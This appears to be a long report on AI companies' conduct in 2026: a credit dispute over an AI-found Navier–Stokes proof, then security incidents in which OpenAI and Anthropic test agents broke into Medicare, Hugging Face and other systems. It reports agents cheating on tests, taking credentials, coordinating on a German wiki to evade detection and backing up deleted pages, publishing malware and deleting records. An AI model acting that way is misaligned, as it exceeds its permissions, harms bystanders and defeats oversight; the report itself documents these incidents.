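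In August OpenAI met about 40 mathematicians. It also had informal contacts at universities, including Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, who sometimes tried its models a few days before release. So by September OpenAI had had plenty of chances to learn what mathematicians objected to.

### The Navier–Stokes solution

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density that can't be compressed, they are

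∂**u**/∂t + (**u**·∇)**u** = ν∆**u** − ∇p + **f**, with ∇·**u** = 0,

where **u** is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (the internal friction that smooths out motion) and **f** any outside force. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a *singularity*, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with a $1 million reward. Under its rules, a smooth outside force may act on the fluid in a disproof. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, where a singularity should be easier to produce because there is no friction to fight.

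On 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the problem by proving that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity while its energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the winning group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the effort began. Another model then checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, in 17 hours. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Aaronson puts it at $15 million or more.

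Twelve hours earlier, according to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, had found a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. With the papers, Buckmaster posted a statement accusing OpenAI of racing him to the larger result and then pressing him to drop his co-author.

Both sides agree that the race began when OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and set its new model, which was still in training, to work on all the open ones. Sam Altman wrote that the rumours were about Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too". The rumours were wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the forced Euler problem, not a Millennium problem. Buckmaster says he emailed an OpenAI mathematician on 3 September,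 while OpenAI's agents were running, to say he had work in the area and would post it shortly. OpenAI says it approached the pair only after finishing, to offer a joint release, and learned then what they had proved.

The two accounts differ most over Buckmaster's conversation on 6 September with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* compares them, but nobody independent has checked either account.

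| Point in dispute | Buckmaster | OpenAI or Bubeck |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed | Bubeck never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work |
| "Why would you ruin your career?" | A threat, after Buckmaster said he would go public | "Extremely poor choice of words", which Bubeck says he took back at once and for which he apologises |
| Human help | A whole team worked on the problem, so "very little human input" was untrue | The team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics |
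| User data | He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and he got no answer about training | Nobody saw their work, but OpenAI "cannot rule out" an indirect effect |

The two men may be describing the same remark about authorship. Bubeck admits saying "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee", but says he was discussing who should write up OpenAI's proof. According to Willison's (2026) summary in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the offer was for Buckmaster to write the paper on OpenAI's result without Alpöge. A company can reasonably object to a competitor's employee signing its work, but it is stranger to offer authorship to an outsider who didn't find the proof. Buckmaster turned the offer down. Altman, however, wrote that his team had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout".

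OpenAI's announcement gives some evidence of how much humans helped. Its staff moved agents off the other Millennium problems, gave them the solution to an easier problem, and used Codex to pass the best ideas from one group to another. The staff steered the agents a lot, though this sounds more like managing the work than doing the mathematics.

### Did the model learn from Buckmaster's drafts?

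The question about data is the most serious and the least settled. OpenAI wrote that no "specific user data was accessed" to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely that the pair's use of its products had improved its models, but said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data" had done so. ("De-identified" means stripped of names and similar details. A mathematical idea survives that perfectly well.)

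华尔街见闻's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, a Chinese account of the dispute, reports Buckmaster saying that there is no evidence OpenAI used his data, but that the method and timing strongly suggest it. The article also reports a firmer denial from OpenAI, which says his Codex prompts could not have influenced the system in any way. That is hard to reconcile with "cannot rule out". The two statements could both be true if, for example, OpenAI had excluded his recent sessions from training but not older data, but neither statement includes that explanation.

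Buckmaster was suspicious partly because OpenAI's proof used an outside force, a route that few people were working on. But OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had also developed the forcing method over several years, and the agents could have found it in the literature because they could read a stored copy of the internet.

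OpenAI's agents also found a singularity in the Euler equations without any outside force. This is a stronger result than the pair's, because zero counts as a smooth force, so it can't have come straight from their drafts. It shows that the model could do original work at this level, but doesn't rule out that it had hints on Navier–Stokes.

TNW suggests that outsiders would need to know which OpenAI plans Buckmaster and Alpöge were on, whether the terms let the company train on their drafts, and what the agents' logs contain to settle the matter. OpenAI holds most of this evidence. Until it releases more, an outsider can reasonably think the model probably didn't need the drafts and still object to relying on OpenAI's word.

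OpenAI's treatment of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa is easier to judge. Aaronson says everyone agrees that the work on both sides built on their approach, but 华尔街见闻 points out that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention them. The company could have named them without losing anything. Córdoba told Scientific American, "We're a little bit in shock."

### Three letters in a week

On 9 September, current and former mathematicians at the California Institute of Technology published a letter against the Caltech Mathathon, a student-organised contest for 100 teams. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised AI credits worth $2 million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助，此前被批抢功制造“垃圾数学* (2026), citing Business Insider. The mathematicians accused AI companies of "a campaign of scientific misinformation about the goals of mathematical research" and complained of "slop mathematics", meaning that a company announces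 a solution and academics then have to check, explain or refute it without pay or credit.

OpenAI withdrew as a sponsor the next day. Its research lead Dan Roberts acknowledged that fast progress in AI was disruptive for mathematics and said that the company wanted more contact with mathematicians (McKay (2026), in *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech ‘Mathathon’*). It's hard to call this a concession, because the people who wrote the letter got OpenAI out of the event but not the change they wanted in how it announced results. The organisers, many of them undergraduates, said they had never meant to cause such controversy.

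On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, which is reproduced in full in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They included Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, although OpenAI had used a video of him to promote its products in May. The medallists argue that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When a person solves a famous problem, the proof usually contains new ideas, which other mathematicians then spend years simplifying and teaching. If companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, mathematicians will have the answers but not the understanding that made them valuable.

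This resembles a common worry about AI alignment, that a system trained to hit a measurable target will hit the target but miss its purpose. The medallists call their problem part of "broader alignment issues" that affect "the whole of society". They don't mention extinction or name OpenAI.

The declaration had over 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), more than four times as many as the Leiden Declaration had in its first days. The comparison is only a rough guide to how fast anger grew over the summer, because the two texts differ in content and one had 25 famous names at the top.

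A third letter, about existential risk, came on 16 September from 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, addressed to the society's president, expresses "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and what it means for humanity, and says that none of the 42 has any significant involvement with AI companies. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) wrote that people often ask whether talk of existential risk is company hype. He answered that mathematicians can see for themselves, "perhaps more than other scientists", that the speed of development is very worrying. Tao supported the letter but couldn't sign because he had worked with the AI industry.

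These Fellows can't be marketing AI, so they are useful witnesses to how fast it is advancing. Like the employees, they know much less about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. The proofs made many mathematicians angry with OpenAI and less trusting of its goodwill, but also raised their opinion of its ability and made some of them readier to believe its employees' warnings.

### Mathematicians who disagreed

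Not everyone thought mathematics had been harmed. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that the field faces a crisis. He distinguishes mathematicians who seek understanding in order to solve problems from those who do the reverse. He thinks the declaration could be read to mean that the first group, which includes him, has the "wrong" temperament. He also worries that the profession might split into bitter camps.

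Gowers disclosed his contacts at OpenAI and said the company had never paid him. He also had reason to resent AI. His Cambridge group was studying how people prove theorems so that computers could do it too. Language models succeeded without the group's insights, which removed one of its main motivations.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, went further and predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argued that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has changed before, and that some accepted proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. He said it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces. His history is accurate, though he works for an AI company. Someone would still have to pay those mathematicians, however, so his argument doesn't answer the Caltech letter.

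Working mathematicians often had mixed reactions. Miek Messerschmidt of the University of the Witwatersrand told Coda Story that he gave Claude a problem that had stumped him. Claude solved it in 30 minutes, and he felt both relieved to be out of a dead end and "disconcerted". Aaronson, who is more excited by the new results than most, conceded that some might call OpenAI's conduct over Navier–Stokes "unsportsmanlike".

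### OpenAI asks for advice

On 21 September OpenAI announced that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and that an independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence would advise the company on how to release the results (OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*).

The group, AGMAI for short, has nine members, including Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, one of the 25 medallists. AGMAI says that OpenAI had asked some of its members about an external advisory board, and that they and the company agreed to form a separate group instead. This group would advise any AI company and publish its recommendations.

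Some mathematicians suspected that AGMAI was a publicity exercise. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, replied that the members take no payment, that nobody else joins their discussions, and that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides their technical support. They had signed nothing restricting what they could say in public, apart from "obvious confidentiality requirements". Hairer also acknowledged that nine people can't represent the whole profession and that the companies can ignore them, and he expected the companies to spin whatever the group said.

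He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians couldn't complain about careless releases and refuse to say how to do better. He also thought that turning OpenAI down would let it portray them as "out of touch luddites". A colleague, Jerome Buzzi, replied under the post that a company with the slightest interest in academic standards could easily have hired some academics. That's true, but hired academics wouldn't have published their advice.

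AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September, after more than 600 mathematicians had answered a survey. It begins by asking AI companies "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models" that other scientists can't use. For companies that continue anyway, it recommends ways to release significant results responsibly. Capucci (2026), a mathematician who liked the document, highlighted its point that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their models.

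A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 preprints on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The three were about 0.4% of the total, and OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly and openly. But 722 manuscripts are far more than human specialists can digest in a week, which is what the medallists had complained about.

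The Association for Human Mathematics responded on 7 October by calling the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urging mathematicians to "discontinue their work with OpenAI" (AHM (2026)). It said that OpenAI had ignored the central premise of AGMAI's position while claiming legitimacy from the group. This criticism is only partly fair, because the model had produced many of the results before AGMAI gave any advice, and OpenAI had asked the group what to do with them. But OpenAI carried on with work that AGMAI had asked it to stop, so it can't cite the group as approving of that work.

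OpenAI then pledged $5 million to the Simons Foundation, which funds mathematics, as Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) reported on 16 October. Aaronson thinks the company spent at least three times that amount on the Navier–Stokes proof.

The profession as a whole didn't back the call for a boycott. Later that month, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and recommended "sustained partnerships" with AI companies, including on AI safety, so long as mathematicians guide the partnerships (Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026)).

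On 26 October OpenAI published a statement called "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding", along with a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models had found the proof on 18 October, nearly three weeks after AGMAI's request to stop. The company waited eight days to publish it, compared with three for Navier–Stokes.

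### The CRISPR-like discovery

Anthropic had a similar dispute with biologists. In September it announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

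Anthropic told the New York Times that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't see them. This answer is clearer than OpenAI's "cannot rule out", and if it is true, the agents can't have got the idea from the team's chats. But outsiders can't easily check it, and it doesn't address Mestre's suspicion about human guidance.

Coincidences like these will probably become common even if every company behaves properly. Once thousands of scientists discuss unpublished work with chatbots, almost any AI discovery in a busy field will overlap with something a user has typed in, so overlap alone is weak evidence of copying. But scientists may stop sharing their drafts because they can't tell whether an overlap is a coincidence or copying.

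### From mathematicians to everyone

Some people conclude from this that a company that treats a small community of experts badly won't be careful with everyone's survival. In "The Mathocalypse", his October post on the flood of new results, Aaronson links the demand for fair treatment of mathematicians to the demand for caution about humanity's future.

Judging how someone will act in large matters from how they act in small ones is less reliable than it feels. In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and found that a child's honesty in one situation only weakly predicted the same child's honesty in another. A company may be more consistent than a child, since the same executives face the same pressures each time. So the reliability of such a judgment depends on how similar the two situations are.

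They overlap most in racing. A rumour about a rival was enough for OpenAI to point an unfinished model at the hardest problems in mathematics within a day, and to move most of its effort to the one where it saw a chance of winning. People who warn about extinction fear this reflex, because a false rumour that a rival is close to superintelligence could set off the same response. In mathematics, the worst result was a quarrel over credit. (OpenAI says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place throughout, and nothing public shows that it skipped a safety step to win.)

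Honesty with scientists also affects whether the public trusts a company's other claims. The public depends on companies to say what their unreleased models can do and how much humans helped, and people disputed OpenAI's descriptions of both within hours. OpenAI's record on honesty is mixed. Its "cannot rule out" statement was a damaging admission that a company concerned only with winning the argument would have left out, but its later, firmer denial makes the admission less impressive.

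Other parts of the case have very little bearing on extinction. A rude phone call is weak evidence about how a company tests its models. Mathematicians disagree about whether a sudden supply of new theorems harms them, but nobody disputes that extinction would be bad. OpenAI also loses little by annoying mathematicians, while its own staff would die in a catastrophe, so they have a strong reason to be careful if they believe in the danger. Different people also make the safety decisions. In the same month as the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI's safety staff stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

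Suppose, for illustration, that companies that would be reckless with superintelligence are twice as likely as careful ones to behave as OpenAI did in September. Someone who had put the chance that OpenAI would be reckless at 50% should then raise it to 67%. That increase matters, but it's far from proof, and most of it should come from the race. Being scrupulous about credit wouldn't show that a company is safe, since it could still have no idea how to align a superintelligence.

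OpenAI's response to pressure may be more informative than the original offence. Within seven weeks it apologised for a remark, gave up a sponsorship, sought independent advice, pledged money and took a little longer to publish a proof, but it kept solving the field's hardest problems. If it used unreleased models for the October proof, as it had for Navier–Stokes, it continued doing what its advisers had asked it to stop. Mathematicians can live with a company that changes only how it presents its work, but better presentation wouldn't do much to reduce the danger of superintelligence, which comes from building it.

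## How have AI companies treated users, bystanders and towns with data centres?

A mathematician who dislikes OpenAI's conduct can refuse to work with it, but a government agency whose website an AI agent breaks into has no such choice, and neither does a household on the same power grid as a data centre. The experiences of these agencies and households matter to the argument about extinction because they can sometimes check what a company tells them. Most people can't see the dangers a company describes, so they have to judge its claims by its record on things they can see.

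### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked a test model how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. The model lacked the safety measures in OpenAI's public products. When it couldn't find the figure, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance, and took internal files, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). That month OpenAI's models also accessed the websites of three other Australian agencies without permission.

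Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. It dates the breach to the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old test runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September.

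The public learned of the break-in about 14 weeks after it happened. OpenAI apparently didn't notice it for nearly eight weeks, then knew for at least four more without telling the agency. The Australian government had the email for the last two weeks. The government was a bit slow, but OpenAI added to the delay by sending the email to a public inbox.

OpenAI's first email was also too reassuring. In it, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials such as passwords. OpenAI apologised less than three weeks later, and according to Stanciuc's account of that apology, the model had taken login credentials along with the files. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but the first email would have given a security team less reason to hurry.

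The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said its models took no records about individual patients or crimes from any of the four agencies. Most of the anger was about the delay. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), said it should have handled its response better, and promised a taskforce of local experts and help with cyber defence. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Kwon said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and supported making such reports mandatory. Sam Altman declined to appear.

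Albanese had been deeply disappointed by the delay but accepted OpenAI's apology fairly warmly. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports him saying that the company had been very constructive and open since the breach became public.

No pollster appears to have measured how the breach affected Australians' trust in OpenAI. A JWS Research survey from August, before anyone outside the company knew about the breach, found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, which could serve as a baseline. The political effect is easier to see. The government set up a taskforce and has more reason to introduce the AI safety law it wants in 2027.

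### The incidents at Hugging Face and on a German wiki

OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face while cheating on a test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. On 21 July, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

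During the clean-up, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters, which exist to protect bystanders, blocked this bystander's requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, instead.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to examine what had happened, but it set the terms. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that they got a few days on site and a window of roughly a week. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after the window closed. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that evaluators' access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion", so they have to think about staying on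 good terms with the company.

In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (4 September), Seetharaman and Satter reported an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a German programming site that anyone can edit. Starting in May, agents made more than 15,000 edits, using the pages to swap tips on cheating at tasks and avoiding detection. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups. Outside researchers found this in late August while searching the internet for stray agents.

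Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. Four people said that others inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said it was "false" that its lawyers had discouraged investigation. It also said the wiki didn't belong in that report because the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

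That last point is reasonable in a narrow sense. But two Democratic congressmen, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. No American law required OpenAI to answer. The EU's AI Act does require reports of serious incidents, and the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received one about the wiki, but wouldn't say when.

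OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" on Saturday 5 September. It said in a statement that its disclosure practices "need to expand" (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). By then its security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least 24 days, but OpenAI still hadn't told Services Australia. It emailed the agency less than a week later.

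### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's admission in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models taking hacking tests broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. In one case, a model published a malicious piece of software that 15 real computers installed within about an hour. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.

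Anthropic identified the first three cases on 24 July and began telling the organisations on 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one of them when it went public. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that Anthropic would have reported a breach "within a matter of days or sooner", and the July dates support this. But Anthropic was much slower to notice cases than to report them, since the fourth went unnoticed in its files for about seven months.

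Anthropic's first account also understated its models' fault. In July the company blamed the incidents mostly on operational failure, because Claude had seemed to believe its targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this in a later assessment, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thinks the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. The later assessment also mentions that one model deleted a company's records, which the July post left out.

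A company that publishes quickly will get some things wrong, and Anthropic corrected itself without anyone forcing it to. It also gave METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with wide access to transcripts and staff, which is a great deal more than OpenAI allowed. (A fifth case is a little different. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in August the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model during the institute's own tests, where the model was meant to have internet access.)

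| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | By 21 July | Hugging Face had already noticed | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | From May | "Weeks" before 4 September | – | Outside researchers, through Reuters, 4 September |
| Medicare (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Albanese, 23 September |
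| First three cases (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Fourth case (Anthropic) | January | August | By the time it published | Anthropic, after 31 August |

OpenAI was not the first to tell the public about any of its three incidents, but it admitted to the Hugging Face breach before anyone else had identified its models.

Most of these cases were discovered because one victim, Hugging Face, had good alarms. It noticed an intruder, which led OpenAI and then Anthropic to go through their old tests. Services Australia noticed nothing until OpenAI emailed it, and neither did the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July. Bystanders like these can check these harms only after somebody tells them where to look.

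A company's disclosure record therefore matters for larger risks too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has had a serious incident recently. If it normally reports nine out of ten such incidents and has reported nothing, the estimate should fall to about 2%. If it normally reports only three out of ten, the estimate should fall only to about 15%. A company with a poor record may therefore reassure very few people when it says it has found nothing, even if that is true.

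The incidents also make the employees' warnings about control easier to believe, although Anthropic found no sign that a model in its cases pursued any goal beyond its assigned task.

### Towns with data centres

AI companies train and run frontier models in data centres, which are warehouses full of computers that need a lot of electricity and, in many designs, a lot of water for cooling. Neighbours complain about the hum of fans and back-up generators, but the most common complaint is about power bills. PJM, the largest American grid, serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. Its independent market monitor calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of making sure the grid would have enough power for one year. That is about $140 per person served, although businesses pay part of it.

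The companies responded with pledges. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, to put back more water than it uses and not to ask for local property tax cuts. OpenAI said the same month that it would pay its own way on energy. In February Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and to cover price increases caused by its demand. The promise on price increases matters most, because a data centre can pay for all its grid upgrades and still raise prices for everyone by competing for a limited supply of power. OpenAI's newsroom page, *Global Affairs*, lists a further announcement on the subject from 5 November, titled "Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure".

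These pledges are hard for residents to check. A household can see its bill go up, but not how much of the increase is due to a data centre rather than gas prices or storm repairs. Effects on water can be just as hard to trace. Beverly and Jeff Morris, who live close to a Meta data centre in Georgia, told reporters in 2025 that their well had started to fail after construction began. Meta commissioned a groundwater study and said the data centre was unlikely to be responsible. To find out the cause, the Morrises would have to trust Meta's study or pay for another.

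Secrecy makes this worse. In Tucson, Arizona, county officials signed non-disclosure agreements about a large data centre called Project Blue, and residents learned from a leaked memo that Amazon's cloud business was behind it. Companies have ordinary reasons to keep quiet before buying land, since sellers raise their prices for a rich buyer. But by the time residents find out which company is behind a project, their officials may already have agreed to most of the plan.

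In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site, which denied the project city water. The developer carried on outside the city limits with a design that uses far less water. The same month, St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year, after another secretive proposal. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of that money was in projects that were delayed, not blocked, and a project that loses a vote may continue with a changed plan, as the one in Tucson did.

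Americans were already divided about living near a data centre before most of the disputes of 2026. In a 2025 poll by Heatmap, an energy news site, 44% said they would welcome one nearby. National polls can miss how local the anger is. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,184 American adults what they would say to the heads of the biggest AI companies. Only 12% mentioned the environment or local communities, but those who did felt very strongly about it.

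No published poll seems to compare trust in AI companies between towns with data centres and similar towns without them. Such a poll would be useful because residents of towns with data centres have dealt with these companies in ways that ChatGPT's users haven't.

### A child and a chatbot

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him for months and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages but no one stepped in.

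OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and introduced parental controls the following month. In court it denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still say something terrible in between. A court can examine the chat logs to see what the product did. The parents say the company's own systems held signs of danger that nobody passed on to the people who needed them. Their complaint is much like the one from Canberra, but the consequences were far worse.

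Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* cites a February 2026 poll in which 85% of parents wanted the law to require that parents be alerted when a child discusses something harmful or illegal with a chatbot. Public Citizen campaigns for regulation and chose polls that support its case, but a majority that large is unlikely to depend on the choice of poll. In May 2025, before the lawsuit, 85% of registered voters were worried about the effect of chatbots and AI companions on children and teenagers.

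### A job and a chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Klarna's own staff fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mostly because it stopped replacing people who left. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again.

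Even in this well-documented case, nobody outside Klarna can say how many jobs AI replaced. The figure of 700 was Klarna's own estimate, and the company had a reason to impress investors because it wanted to sell shares. Someone who never gets hired also can't know whether a chatbot is the reason.

Frontier companies have mostly answered fears about jobs by agreeing with them. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The warning was candid, but a young person looking for office work may reasonably wonder why he is also selling AI. The public seems to have believed the general message. In a Quinnipiac poll that Public Citizen cites, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, rising to 81% of Generation Z.

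An effect of all this on trust is surprisingly hard to find. According to Public Citizen, a Pew report of April 2025 found that 59% of the public had little or no confidence in American companies' handling of AI. Pew's survey of February 2026 found the same share, although the Raine lawsuit and the votes in Tucson and St Charles had all happened in between. Perhaps these grievances mostly angered people who already distrusted the companies, or perhaps good experiences with AI offset them. Both surveys are too early to reflect the agent incidents.

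### Do present grievances crowd out extinction?

Some people who worry about extinction fear that power bills and chatbots will use up the public's attention. (Experiments have tested the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and found no sign of it.)

Residents in Tucson fought over water, electricity and secrecy, and extinction played no real part, which appears to support this view. But they had good reason to leave extinction out even if they were very worried about it, because a city council can refuse a water connection but can do nothing about superintelligence.

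In Australia, by contrast, a break-in over skin medicine statistics gave the government another reason to pass a law on AI safety. The grievance was about a company losing control of its AI, so it led directly to the larger question of safety, which a dispute about data centre noise probably wouldn't do.

YouGov's interviews come closest to a direct comparison, because people could raise whatever they liked. Of the participants, 29% raised jobs, 20% long-term existential risk and 12% local or environmental effects. They had all chosen to chat with an AI interviewer and don't represent the country, but some were clearly thinking about extinction. Those who raised it returned to it nearly six times each, on average, in conversations of at most 12 questions.

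The same interviews could test the crowding-out theory properly. If worrying about jobs had no effect on worrying about existential risk, about 69 of the 1,184 people should have raised both. A much lower number would suggest that one concern pushes out the other, while a much higher number would suggest that the two go together, or that some people talk more and so raise more concerns of any kind. YouGov has the transcripts but hasn't published how many people raised both.

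## Have the warnings made a slowdown more likely?

The warnings have probably made a slowdown more likely, but by less than the headlines of September 2026 suggested. American politicians had proposed a ban on superintelligence and a joint slowdown by the companies five days before Jacob Coxon posted his thread. A party that wants stricter rules on AI then won Congress in the November elections, although hardly any voters named AI as their most important issue. People who want a slowdown can mean anything from a six-week delay at one company to a treaty with inspectors, and these need very different amounts of trust.

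### Four ways to slow down

A single company can delay its own work without a new law or agreement from rivals, as Anthropic did with a training run in November. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wants AI progress to stop now, "starting unilaterally with Anthropic and/or OpenAI", according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). He concedes that unilateral pauses "can't hold for long". Outsiders also have to take the company's word that it gave something up.

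An agreement between companies would slow down more of the industry, but each company has to believe the others will keep to it. In the race described earlier, a company was better off slowing down only if it was more than half sure its rival would slow down too. Independent inspectors could give companies that confidence if every company let them in.

A national law binds every AI company in the country, whether or not the companies trust each other. But voters and legislators have to trust the regulator, and the regulator needs accurate information from the companies. In August, Anthropic gave the public a more reassuring account of its acceleration than it gave METR, so a regulator would want the legal power to see the private account.

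Governments that distrust each other can make an international deal if each can check what the other is doing. Yonadav Shavit described one way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors would track where the chips go. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors could test whether the recorded training produces the saved snapshots. No countries have agreed to anything like this, and the method would catch less as researchers find ways to train dangerous models on fewer chips.

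### What politicians did, and when

Nothing above the line for 8 September can be an effect of Coxon's thread.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI |
| 23 July | Two congressmen introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 3 September | State lawmakers call for a joint pacing framework; Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
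| **8 September** | **Coxon posts his thread** |
| 10 September | Donald Trump says he has no concerns about extinction |
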